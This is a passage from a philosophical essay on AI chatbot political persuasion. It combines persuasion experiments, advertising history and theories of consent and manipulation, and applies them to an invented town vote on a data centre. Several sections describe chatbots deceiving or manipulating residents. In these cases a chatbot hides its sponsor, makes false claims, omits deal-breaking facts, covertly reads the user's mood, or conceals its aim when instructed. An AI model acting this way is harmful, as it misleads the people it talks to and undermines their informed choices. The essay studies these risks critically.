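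Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital advertisements shown more than 1.1 million times and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. They note that this fits 59 earlier experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck on television advertisements from the 2016 presidential race, which found small but detectable effects. Coppock thought those effects could still decide a close election.

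A vote on a data centre probably leaves more room for persuasion, since the ballot shows no party label and many residents won't have a settled view. According to The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work*, television advertisements have a larger, though still small, effect in contests below the top of the ticket.

### Chatbots against real advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le, offers the most direct comparison between chatbots and campaign advertising. It reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models released in 2025.

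In the first experiment, some participants watched a 43-second campaign advertisement arguing that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college fees. The advertisement raised the share who agreed by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points. The researchers also planned to test an advertisement opposing a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault meant participants saw a blank page. They instead used an estimate from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The advertisement's estimated effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

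This is good evidence that a conversation with a recent chatbot changes more minds than a short advertisement, at least for a few minutes. But the conversations could last more than eight minutes, and the 43-second immigration advertisement had two-thirds as much effect. Because the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, the experiment cannot show which effect would have lasted longer.

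The second experiment compared four models, without any advertisements. Each model argued against what the participant already believed. Half of the chatbots had a plain instruction to persuade, and the others had the fact-heavy instruction that worked best in the British experiments. The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of people taking the chatbot's side.

| Model | Plain instruction | Told to use facts |
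|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Averaged over both instructions, Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least, as in the first experiment. The instruction to use facts nearly halved GPT-5's effect, and GPT-4.1 had also done worse with it. The gains for Claude and Grok are less certain, because in the first experiment they were under one point and could easily have been due to chance.

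These results make it less clear how much facts matter. Chen, Kalla and Le suggest that the instruction works better with some models than others. They also point out that the election experiments in Canada and Poland tested a ban on facts, not an instruction to use more of them. Newer models may also give plenty of facts without being told to, in which case asking for more makes little difference.

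When the researchers had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations, citing sources and numbers showed no clear link with how far people's views moved. Urging people to do something, such as call their state representative, showed the strongest link. This doesn't show that the urging changed their minds, because a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already being persuaded.

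None of these figures predicts votes, because advertisements and chatbots probably both lose some of their effect outside a survey. Chatbots may lose less, because people who choose to chat are at least paying attention, but nobody has measured this.

### What carries over from the 1950s

The comparison holds most clearly when sponsors are hidden. The tobacco company stayed out of sight behind Bernays's marchers. Packard found that professional fundraisers also stayed hidden in small towns, where residents tended to resent them. The fundraisers planned the appeal, and local volunteers asked for the money. A developer could likewise pay for a chatbot that introduces itself as a neighbourhood information service.

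Persuaders also still borrow authority. Bernays used doctors to sell bacon, and a chatbot can cite research. In a sample conversation from the college-fees experiment, the chatbot told a sceptical participant that "studies show" the policy helps state economies, mentioning California and Texas but not naming any study.

Persuaders also researched individuals long before AI. The fundraiser John Price Jones kept files on more than 66,000 people who had given large sums. Seven people updated these from newspapers and company reports, and his fundraisers used the files to see which weakness to appeal to in each person. This was almost tailoring in the modern sense, but the expense was only worthwhile for rich donors. Chatbots make it affordable to tailor messages to people of ordinary means as well.

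Mid-century marketers had also noticed that changing what people say may not change what they do. Packard describes a ketchup company whose customers complained about the bottle and told interviewers they would prefer a different one. When the company sold the new bottle in test markets, shoppers overwhelmingly rejected it, including people who had asked for it. The petition experiments found a similar gap between opinions and signatures. Even if Dichter's explanations involving mistresses were wrong, he may therefore have been right that facts are not enough to make people act.

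### A message that can answer back

The yellow detergent box worked by association. It carried no factual claim, so a housewife had nothing to check or disprove. Many political advertisements of the period worked similarly. Rosser Reeves, who devised the Republicans' short television spots in 1952, imagined a voter hesitating between two voting levers as if between two brands of toothpaste, and choosing the name that had made the strongest impression.

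A chatbot does much better here, because it makes claims that can be true or false and the voter can question them. In the sample conversation, the participant objected that long-term benefits would not solve the immediate problems, and the chatbot replied with arguments about costs and college places. A resident worried about her well could ask the developer's chatbot about groundwater and get an answer in seconds, which no poster or television spot could give her. If the answer is accurate, she knows more about the decision than before.

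She probably can't tell whether what the chatbot says is accurate. It writes fluently about water tables, tax law and turbine noise, so it sounds like an expert on all of them. If she doubts its figure for water use, the easiest check is to ask the chatbot, which will defend the figure.

Packard thought the public had a strong defence against the persuaders, because "we can choose not to be persuaded" once we know what they are doing. That is reasonable advice about packaging, since a shopper who learns that three differently coloured boxes contain the same detergent can ignore the colours. But someone who learns that chatbots persuade people with long lists of factual claims still doesn't know which claims are false.

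### Who else hears the argument

Everyone in a television audience, including the other party and the press, saw the same advertisement, so an opponent could answer it the next day. *Techniques of Persuasion*, published in the New Zealand newspaper The Press in 1958, saw no cause for real alarm about the new advertising, partly because people could defend themselves with ridicule and laughter. Ridicule is much easier when everybody has seen the same advertisement.

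A conversation with a chatbot is usually private. If it tells one resident that the data centre will lower her electricity bill and another that the data centre will pay for the library, opponents may never hear either claim. A campaign can mislead a whole town this way with a few lines of instructions that voters never see. Door-to-door canvassing is also private, but misleading a town that way took dozens of volunteers, any of whom could have told a reporter.

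It might help if both sides had chatbots, and any campaign can probably get one. The models in these experiments argued for whichever side the researchers assigned them, with only one recorded refusal. That doesn't guarantee equal results. All four models in the second experiment moved people further towards the liberal position than towards the conservative one, although this may reflect who took part or which issues the researchers chose. More importantly, a resident may talk to only one of the two chatbots and never hear the other side's answer.

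### Speed and cost

Advertisers used to learn slowly what persuaded people. At the advertising agency McCann-Erickson, one of the more careful researchers interviewed 300 to 400 people in depth, checked the findings with a questionnaire sent to as many as 3,000, and then tested the finished advertisements on selected consumers. Modern campaigns can do better by running early field experiments to find out which voters they can persuade. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman report that this gained Working America, a canvassing organisation, 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than relying on polls and intuition. A chatbot can adjust its argument within a single conversation, and a company that keeps the transcripts can train the next version on them.

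Advertising may still have the advantage on cost. Chen and colleagues estimate that a month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes. They estimate that showing half of American adults an advertisement inviting them to chat with an AI would win 57,000 votes. But the YouTube figure uses the lowest expert guess about how well advertisements work outside a survey. With the median guess, the YouTube advertisements would win nearly 300,000 votes.

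### Which differences matter for consent

Most of these numbers measure effectiveness, which is separate from consent. Suppose only one resident believes a leaflet's false claim that the data centre will take no water from the town's supply. The leaflet failed as propaganda, but it still tricked her into her vote. If an honest chatbot wins over 1,000 residents with accurate figures that they have the time and means to check, it has tricked nobody. The number of people persuaded indicates how much of the result a campaign may have caused, which matters a great deal in a close vote, but not whether the campaign treated any of those people fairly.

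The cost of persuading each voter also matters mainly for effectiveness, unless it is so high that only one side can afford to take part. Fast learning is more worrying, because its effect depends on what the system learns to do. A chatbot that learns to explain the water supply more clearly makes residents better able to decide. If the developer rewards it only for changing minds, it may instead learn to give more facts than anyone can check.

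Consent depends more on whether the resident knows who is behind the message, can question and check it, and is likely to hear the other side's reply. She can't question a detergent box but can question a chatbot, which is a real advantage over most mid-century advertising. However, a chatbot can easily leave her unaware of who is behind it or unlikely to hear the other side. A campaign could fix some of this by naming its sponsor, linking to evidence from somebody other than the developer and publishing what its chatbot tells people. These steps might make the chatbot less persuasive, and a developer who is behind in the polls has little reason to take them voluntarily.

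## How approval could give a right to decide

Suppose the developer's chatbot persuades 401 of the invented town's 20,000 voters to switch from No to Yes, just enough for the data centre to win by 10,001 votes to 9,999. Does the council now have the right to sign the lease, and should the 9,999 who voted No accept that it does? Philosophers disagree about why a vote gives anyone such a right, and the chatbot's influence matters much more on some of their accounts than on others.

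### Consent

In *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke started with people who are free and owe obedience to nobody. He argued that they can give up that freedom only by their own consent, which they do by agreeing with others to form a community. Every member consents to this. But the community then has to act as one body, and Locke thought a body must go where the greater force carries it, which means following the majority. Anyone who joins has therefore agreed in advance to accept some decisions she will vote against. Locke saw no workable alternative, since some members will always be ill or busy, and the rest will disagree.

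So even on Locke's account, the Yes vote doesn't count as consent from the people who voted No. At most, they consented to the town's way of deciding, and most of them were never asked about that. Locke's solution was tacit consent, which people give without saying so. He thought that anyone who owned land in a country, lodged there for a week or merely travelled on its roads was obliged to obey its laws while there.

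Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, thought this absurd. A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving his country. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who hardly consents to the captain's authority by staying, since his only alternative is to jump into the sea. The objection is weaker for a town, which is easier to leave than a country, although a resident may struggle to sell a house next to a data centre.

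The American philosopher A. John Simmons took consent more seriously than Hume did, but reached a similar conclusion. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he argued that people consent only if they mean to, know what they are doing and do it freely. Silence can be consent. If a chairman moves a board meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections, members who keep quiet have agreed to come on Tuesday. But they must know that he is asking, and the consequences of objecting must not be too harsh. Their silence would not count as consent if he told objectors to cut off an arm. Simply living in a town does not count as consent to be governed, because nobody asks residents a question like the chairman's.

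Simmons also pointed out that majority rule fits badly with Locke's starting point. If only my own consent can bind me, other people's consent can't, even if they are the majority. He quotes a joke by Jeremy Bentham, in which a ruler of Morocco assures his people that they obey only laws that have their "virtual consent", because he makes all the laws as their virtual representative.

Voting looks more like consent than living somewhere does. The political theorist John Plamenatz thought that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the winner's authority. Simmons replied that most people vote without meaning to give anybody rights over them. A vote usually expresses approval, which is an attitude, whereas consent is an act. In a later chapter, *Political Obligation and Authority*, he adds that we expect laws to bind non-voters as much as voters, so the obligation can't come from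 voting.

Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends Locke by reading him as a lawyer would. On this reading, people consent expressly when they seek to vote, and tacit consent is only a presumption, which they can rebut. A resident who registered to vote would then have accepted majority rule in the town. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, the American philosopher David Estlund instead argues that a refusal can fail to count, just as most people agree that forced or uninformed consent doesn't count. In his example, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help the injured after a crash, and the passenger objects that he never agreed to take her orders. He would be wrong to refuse, so his refusal doesn't release him. If it would be equally wrong to reject a fair way of settling the town's disputes, the 9,999 are in the passenger's position. But that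 argument depends on the method being fair, and it works whether or not anybody has consented.

On a consent theory, therefore, the council's right to sign comes from residents' acceptance of the charter, if they did accept it. The chatbot can't change whether they accepted it years ago, but it does affect what the developer can claim about the 10,001 who voted Yes. Hume thought consent mixed with fraud could not have much authority. Later in the *Second Treatise*, Locke called it a great breach of trust for a ruler to use public money and offices to win over electors, and to fill the legislature with people who had promised their votes before hearing the debate. His complaint would apply more directly to the council, if it had paid for the chatbot, than it does to a private developer.

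### An equal say

Thomas Christiano, another American philosopher, starts from disagreement. His *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011) summarises his book's argument. The members of a society need common laws, but they disagree about what justice requires, and each has an interest in having her judgement respected. The society must therefore treat them as equals in a way they can all see, which it does by giving each an equal say. A resident who defied the result because she was sure of her own view would be putting her judgement above everybody else's. On this account, the vote binds the 9,999 although they never agreed to it, because each of them counted for as much as anyone on the winning side. As Viehoff notes in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, people can hold this view without believing that democracy makes the best decisions.

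Every resident had one vote, but the developer also had software that could talk to thousands of them at once. *On Having an Equal Say* offers a comparison with a jury. An expert witness may decisively influence the verdict, but the jurors still make it, because only they have the power to decide. By the same reasoning, the residents made the town's decision, however much the chatbot influenced them. But the paper also argues that jurors and citizens need protection from illicit influences if their power is to be more than nominal. In a trial, the other side can cross-examine the expert in front of the whole jury, but nobody cross-examines a chatbot that is talking to one resident in private.

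Marmor argues in *Authority Equality and Democracy* that different principles of equality should apply to discussing a question and to deciding it. That seems right, because influence can't be equal the way votes can. Some neighbours are better informed or more eloquent than others, and a town could equalise their influence only by stopping people from talking. It is more reasonable to require that each side get a fair chance to make its case. A residents' group could probably afford a chatbot, but would find it much harder to match one that the developer had trained on conversations in other towns.

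In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, Christiano himself warns of this kind of inequality, in which some people may have the means to use algorithmic messaging and the sophistication to resist it, while others are vulnerable to manipulation.

Christiano's account of authority allows for degrees. A decision has no authority if it clearly violates basic democratic or liberal rights, and he thinks that even barring one innocent citizen from an election or two can justify overturning it. Other failures only weaken authority. The University of Arizona's page on *The Constitution of Equality* gives the example of persistent minorities, groups that lose vote after vote. An advantage in persuasion looks more like one of these lesser failures, because every resident could still vote and nobody can tell exactly how far the advantage tilted the result. So the Yes vote probably binds the town,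 but less firmly than after a balanced campaign. If the chatbot had given No supporters the wrong polling date, it would have come close to taking away their votes, and the result might have no authority.

### An exchange of reasons

A coin toss would also treat every resident equally, but few people would want to settle the lease that way. Christiano can reply that, unlike a coin toss, a vote depends on everyone's judgement. But if a vote deserves respect because it expresses people's judgement, it should also matter how they reached that judgement.

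The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made this central to his work. *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962) describes the coffee houses and salons of the eighteenth century, where private people met to argue about public affairs and a good argument was supposed to count for more than the speaker's rank. In practice, the poor and most women were excluded. Habermas argued that by the twentieth century public relations had taken over much of this public life, and he used Bernays's phrase "engineering of consent" for its central task. A company presents its private interest as the public's, and people who respond to the campaign believe they are forming an opinion as responsible citizens, so their agreement looks like the result of a public debate even though none took place.

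Habermas later explained how a vote could have authority. *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) holds that laws are legitimate only if all citizens could agree to them in a reasoned discussion. Because people have to act before they all agree, they vote, and the result stands as the best conclusion so far. The losers don't have to admit they were wrong, but they do have to refrain from acting on their own view until they have persuaded enough people. The discussion therefore has to stay open after the vote.

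The American philosopher Joshua Cohen set out the conditions more exactly in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). A decision is legitimate if equals could reach a free and reasoned agreement on it. In Cohen's ideal procedure, participants must give reasons for and against each proposal, and wealth and power have no effect on whose reasons prevail. Everyone has the same standing to propose and criticise, and they look for reasons that all of them can accept. If they still disagree, they vote. Cohen thought that people who had tried to justify their proposals to one another would probably vote differently from people who had considered only their own interests.

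Cohen offers this ideal as a model for institutions to follow, so his account need not condemn every real vote for falling short of it. No real town decides anything this way, but some votes come much closer than others. It is harder to say what kind of reasons people should have to give. Christiano treats Cohen as his main opponent in one chapter, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Constitution of Equality*. He accepts that citizens will vote on ideas of justice they know to be controversial. A resident who believes that nobody should build powerful AI may have no argument that her neighbours accept, but it would be odd to tell her that her No vote counts for less.

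By this standard, the chatbot does better than Bernays's cigarette march, because it gives reasons and answers objections. But nothing the resident tells it about her well will stop it from arguing for Yes, and the developer may never learn what she said. Human canvassers rarely change sides either, but they can report that a whole street is worried about its wells. Even if everything the chatbot says is true, thousands of private conversations don't amount to a public debate. On this account, the Yes vote carries little authority unless the town also held one.

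Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a collective will has no form independent of the procedure used to express it. If they are right, we can't correct for the chatbot's influence by treating the town's opinion before the campaign, when 48% favoured Yes, as its true will. People had formed those earlier opinions in another way, perhaps with even less thought.

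### A tendency to get things right

Argument may also matter because it helps people avoid mistakes. Estlund argues, in an account he calls epistemic proceduralism, that a democratic decision has authority partly because the procedure tends to produce good decisions. Christiano emphasises instead that the procedure visibly treats people as equals.

Estlund compares a vote to a jury trial in *Democratic Authority* (2008). We should respect the verdict of a properly run trial even when the jury is wrong, but we would not have the same reason to respect it if the jury had tossed a coin. A vote can likewise bind people who think the result is mistaken, if the method does better than chance and every reasonable person could accept that method.

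Estlund argues that knowing better than other people doesn't make someone their boss, whereas Bernays wanted an "intelligent minority" in charge. If the town let hydrologists and economists decide for the sake of reliability, it would need a way of choosing them that every reasonable resident could accept. Residents may disagree about that as much as they disagree about the data centre.

A small change in voters' accuracy can greatly change the reliability of a majority vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that if each voter is more likely than not to choose the better option, and all of them judge independently, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If 20,000 voters each have a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.8% of the time, but this falls to about 0.2% if false claims reduce each voter's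 chance to 49%.

These figures aren't realistic estimates, because real voters don't judge independently, especially if many of them have talked to the same chatbot. Estlund doesn't base his account on the theorem. But it does show why errors in the same direction are so damaging. Many of the residents' mistakes cancel out if they differ, but not if a chatbot has given 4,000 people the same wrong figure for water use.

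False claims were about as persuasive as true ones in the debating experiments, so a chatbot's success at persuading residents is poor evidence that its side is right. But an accurate chatbot could make the vote more reliable, because residents can judge the building better if they know how much water it will use.

Critics can fairly ask how anyone could tell whether a town tends to decide well when its residents disagree about what a good decision is. Water bills and tax receipts will eventually show which forecasts were wrong, but not whether the town should have wanted a data centre. On this account, a vote that followed widespread false claims would have weak authority even if the data centre turned out well, because the town would have chosen well by luck.

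### A competition for votes

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that people think less carefully about politics than about their own work and purchases, partly because they have so little influence over the outcome. He concluded that politicians and interest groups can shape what people want, much as advertisers do, so the popular will is largely manufactured. He thought consumers had a better defence than voters, because advertising can't keep selling a bad cigarette forever to smokers who have tried it, whereas voters can seldom test a policy that way.

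Schumpeter nevertheless defended democracy, which he redefined as a method in which individuals gain the power to make political decisions by competing for people's votes. Voters choose their leaders and can later remove them, but leave policy to those leaders. In his view, approval gives the winners authority because they won it in an open competition and will have to compete again.

If leaders can manufacture the approval that puts them in office, it is hard to see why winning should give them any right to rule. Schumpeter offers little reply, because he was more interested in how democracy works than in why people should obey. The political scientist Adam Przeworski gave a better answer in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy: A Defense* (1999). He argued that losers with a real chance of winning next time have a reason to accept defeat instead of fighting, and that peaceful changes of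 government are valuable even if elections achieve nothing else. This answer depends on real competition, which might not survive if only one party had access to the most persuasive chatbots.

The town's vote doesn't fit this account well, because residents were voting on a building, not choosing councillors. Schumpeter would presumably have left the decision to the council, and a manufactured Yes would hardly have surprised him. On this account, winning office gives the council the right to sign the lease. Angry residents can vote the council out, but that is a weak remedy if the lease will outlast several councils.

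### Where the verdicts differ

The table compares two versions of the campaign. In the fair one, the chatbot is accurate and residents also hear the case for No in public debate. In the misleading one, many of the chatbot's claims are false and most of the people it talks to never hear a reply.

| What gives authority | After a fair campaign | After a misleading campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Actual consent (Locke, Simmons) | Binds residents who accepted majority rule | Binds the same people, but misled Yes voters gave no informed consent |
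| An equal say (Christiano) | Binds everyone | Binds, but less firmly |
| An exchange of reasons (Habermas, Cohen) | Binds everyone | Little or none |
| Reliability (Estlund) | Binds everyone | Weak, or none if the method is no better than chance |
| Competition for office (Schumpeter) | The council may decide | The council may decide |

None of these accounts implies that using a chatbot is enough to invalidate the vote, or that people who voted No have consented. They disagree mainly about how a misleading campaign affects the result. Christiano gives the best explanation of why the losers should accept a result they never agreed to. But equality alone doesn't adequately address the case of a town whose residents all voted on the same false figures, so Habermas, Cohen and Estlund seem right that the quality of the campaign affects how much authority the result has.

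### When a flawed vote still binds

A result can be flawed without being void. If the clerk reversed the totals, or the council kept one street off the electoral roll, the vote would give the council no authority to sign. If the chatbot exaggerated the tax revenue, the council still has a mandate, but a flawed one. Residents should probably comply with the result for now, although it deserves less weight than an honestly won vote.

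Suppose instead that the losing side could ignore any vote it thought was won unfairly. Opponents could reject a Yes because of the exaggerated tax revenue, and supporters could reject a No because of a false rumour in a local Facebook group that data centres cause cancer. Each side would be judging its own case, and since almost every campaign includes some false claims, the losers could almost always find a reason to ignore the result.

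Hume thought that people should obey governments because society could not otherwise survive, whether or not anyone had consented. He made a similar point about property. If we trace the ownership of any piece of land back far enough, we will find fraud or injustice, but people still need to know who owns what. Even Simmons, who doubts that most citizens have a general duty to obey the law, accepts that it can be wrong to undermine the useful work of a decent state.

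The 9,999 should comply and not block the construction lorries, but they can still oppose the decision by going to court, campaigning for another vote or trying to replace the council. The council can still refuse the lease, and it should not assume that residents knew what they were approving. The developer might get a valid lease, but it could not honestly claim that the town had given its informed agreement.

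The case for complying is weaker when a decision is hard to undo. People who lose a vote on parking charges can reasonably wait for the next vote, but by the time the town votes on the data centre again, the developer may already have built it.

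## When influence cancels consent

If a surgeon lies to a patient about what an operation is for, she has not really agreed to it, and the surgeon has no right to operate even though her signature on the consent form is genuine. People who complain that a campaign manufactured its result often mean something similar. But a vote differs from a signature on a consent form, and philosophers disagree about which kinds of influence count as manipulation.

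### Patients and buyers

Lies, pressure and missing information can each cancel a person's consent. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), the philosopher Tom Dougherty argued that consent to sex is invalid if one person lies about a deal-breaker, a fact that would have made the other refuse, even if most people would find that fact trivial. By contrast, if a seller deceives a buyer about something important, contract law usually lets the buyer cancel the contract, but the contract stands until she does.

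Pressure is harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with him. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden and her co-authors call this manipulation and place it between persuasion and coercion. Contract law has a similar idea, undue influence, for cases where one person exploits another's trust or dependence.

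A doctor must also volunteer the main risks of an operation, whereas a car dealer needn't mention that the dealer across the road is cheaper. Even a doctor who leaves nothing out has to choose how to describe the risks. Some evidence suggests that more patients agree to an operation when they hear that 90% of people survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Philosophers haven't settled whether a surgeon who takes advantage of this is manipulating the patient. Faden and Beauchamp's definition of manipulation suggests that the surgeon is, because it covers any deliberate influence that works through mental processes "other than those involved in understanding".

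### What a ballot changes

A patient can change her mind before surgery, and a deceived buyer can ask for a refund. A voter can't withdraw her ballot once it is in the box, because nobody can tell which one is hers. She shouldn't be able to prove how she voted either, because she could then sell her vote. Cancelling her vote could also change the result for thousands of neighbours, most of whom may have known what they were voting for.

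Pressure matters less in a secret ballot than in a doctor's office. A chatbot can nag a resident or make her feel guilty, but she can agree with it to end the conversation and then vote No. A petition protects her much less, because she may sign it during the conversation, under her own name.

Missing information can't cancel a vote the way it cancels consent to surgery. A surgeon may not operate on a conscious adult who has no idea what the operation is, but a resident who has read nothing about the data centre still gets a full vote. Requiring voters to be informed would mean testing their knowledge, and southern American states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. The case is different if the council or the developer deliberately hides something voters need to know, because it is then responsible for their ignorance.

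Deception is the closest parallel. Suppose the developer's chatbot falsely tells 4,000 residents that the cooling system will take no water from the town's wells. Many of them don't care about the wells and would have voted the same way regardless. But a resident who depends on her own well would have voted No had she known the truth, so her Yes was not informed approval. Yes won the town's vote by 10,001 to 9,999, so two residents like her would have been enough to reverse the result. If Yes had won by 2,000 votes, reversing the result would have taken just over 1,000 such residents.

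Nobody could count these people reliably, because ballots are secret and voters are poor judges of what changed their minds. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the US Supreme Court found no evidence that a speech by the Secretary of Agriculture in support of a referendum among wheat farmers had misled any voter or influenced the outcome. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) calls the speech arguably manipulative.

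### Four accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Bernays's cigarette march fits this definition well, because newspaper readers knew about the march but not about the tobacco company behind it. Lyndon Johnson's 1964 "Daisy" advertisement does not fit. It showed a small child counting petals as she picked them off a flower, then a nuclear explosion, implying that his opponent would start a war. Noggle points out that people often cite it as a classic case of manipulation, even though its purpose was obvious.

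Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, instead defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person making a choice should focus on what matters most to it. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by making him suspect his innocent wife of infidelity, until he is wildly jealous. On this account, the Daisy advertisement was manipulative if Johnson's campaign stirred up more fear than it thought the danger deserved.

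Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. One of his examples is a campaign advertisement that shows ugly photographs of an opponent and plays frightening music while an announcer reads accurate quotations out of context. Sunstein admits that the word "sufficiently" leaves the boundary open. Without it, the definition would also cover a friend who describes a holiday in a cheerful voice.

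In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), the political theorist Robert Goodin defined manipulation as influence that is deceptive and goes against people's "putative will", meaning what they would have decided without that influence. If a candidate hides his support for an unpopular policy, he manipulates the voters who would otherwise have rejected him. He also deceives those who would have voted for him anyway, but on Goodin's definition he doesn't manipulate them.

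Most of these definitions were written with human manipulators in mind, such as Iago, who knows what he is doing. It is doubtful whether a chatbot intends anything. Noggle notes that a single campaign advertisement may be the work of dozens of people, so it can be unclear whose beliefs determine whether it is manipulative. The same problem arises with a campaign's chatbot, because one company trained the model, the campaign wrote its instructions, and perhaps nobody at either read the sentence that changed a resident's mind.

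The philosopher Michael Klenk offers a way round this problem. He thinks influence is manipulative when the person using it doesn't care whether their method gives others good reasons. That would cover a developer who trains a chatbot only to change opinions and never checks how it does so.

### Four chatbots

The table shows whether four hypothetical versions of the town's chatbot would be manipulative under each account. All four say that they work for the developer. The balanced chatbot gives accurate facts for and against the data centre. The selective one gives accurate facts, but only those in favour, and the inaccurate one adds false claims to these. The mood-reading one secretly adjusts its tone to signs of how the resident is feeling, such as how fast she types.

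| Chatbot | Hidden influence | Faulty thinking or feeling | Too little reflection | Deception against a person's will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | No | No | No | No |
| Selective | Unclear | Yes, if it deliberately creates a false picture | Unclear | Yes, if the omission deceives her and changes her vote |
| Inaccurate | Yes | Yes, if the developer knows the facts are false | Yes | Yes, if it changes her vote |
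| Mood-reading | Yes | Yes, if it is meant to give her feelings that don't fit the facts | Probably | Yes, if the secrecy deceives her and changes her vote |

The balanced chatbot may change a resident's vote without manipulating her, because accurate information can show her that the data centre would serve her aims better or worse than she had thought.

The inaccurate chatbot is almost as easy to judge, unless the model generated a false figure that the developer believed. In that case, nobody has manipulated the resident on Noggle's 1996 account. But she still gave her approval because of a false belief, as a patient might if the surgeon had misread her scan. Whether her approval was informed depends on what she believed, and the developer's honesty affects only how much we should blame the developer.

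The mood-reading chatbot is more complicated because it reads the resident's mood in secret, whether or not this harms her judgment. If she is worried about a real danger to her well and the chatbot calms her, her feelings no longer fit the facts. If it detects that she is tired and shortens its answers, it may help her think. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right, which in this case could be her right to privacy. That seems the best way to judge covert sensing that doesn't change how someone votes. The developer has wronged the resident, but her vote still expresses her own view. If the sensing did change her vote, by calming a fear she had good reason to feel, her approval is worth much less.

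### True but one-sided

The selective chatbot is the hardest to judge and probably the most common. A campaign has a strong reason to leave out the weak points in its case, and some reason not to lie, because its opponents might catch it. In the largest chatbot experiments, about four in five claims were more accurate than not, although each chatbot argued for only one side. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for chatbots in real campaigns.

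True statements can mislead people. Sunstein imagines officials warning people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change some habit. The warning is accurate, but the risk would rise only from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, and far fewer people would worry if they heard those figures. Sunstein considers this at least mildly manipulative, though he thinks it might be justified if it saved enough lives. Opponents of the data centre could present the risk from its diesel generators the same way.

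An experiment on book recommendations suggests that a chatbot can strongly influence people's choices while saying little that is false. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, a fifth of which the researchers had picked at random to be "sponsored". With a search engine that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did.

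The chatbot rarely made things up outright. It wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about each of the others, which it often described flatly or with caveats. The more it did this, the more likely people were to choose a sponsored book. Lavish praise for the sponsored books was not clearly linked to people's choices, possibly because the chatbot used it in nearly every conversation. These are correlations, since the chatbot chose its own tactics in each conversation. But a developer's chatbot could easily do the same by writing a warm paragraph about tax revenue and a dull sentence about water.

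Whether this kind of selection undermines consent depends largely on what else people hear. Nobody accuses a defence lawyer of tricking the jury when she leaves out the evidence against her client, because the prosecutor will present it. A doctor who mentioned only the benefits of an operation would be deceiving his patient, who relies on him for both sides. A selective chatbot is like the lawyer if the resident knows whose side it is on and will also hear the case for No. It is like the doctor if it presents itself as a neutral guide, or if it is her only source of information about the project.

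The same conversation could therefore be fair campaigning in a town with a lively public debate and deceptive in a town without one. What the chatbot leaves out also matters. Any resident can see from the drawings that the building will be ugly, even if the chatbot doesn't mention it, but if it leaves out that the cooling system will draw on the wells, it may be hiding a deal-breaker from people who had no reason to ask.

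### What a label can do

Salvi and colleagues tested whether telling people about hidden influence reduces its effect. They warned some participants that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelled those books "Sponsored". Of these participants, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 percentage points fewer than without the warning and labels. This difference could be due to chance. The true reduction could be as large as about 12 points, or there might be none. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers tested the labels in a separate study a few weeks later.

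The labels did help people notice the chatbot's favouritism, though less than one might expect. Asked afterwards which books it had favoured, participants averaged 35% accuracy with the labels and 18% without them. When the researchers instead told the chatbot to hide its aim, accuracy fell to 9.5%. The chatbot also became less persuasive, but 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book.

A voter might resist better than these readers did, because the researchers had asked the readers not to look the books up online, nobody argued for the other books, and choosing the wrong novel does little harm. But results for political messages are similar. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages on policies such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some people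 that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. The labels made no clear difference to this, although about 95% of the people who saw one believed it. In the experiment on college fees, the chatbot was also just as persuasive when it said it was an AI.

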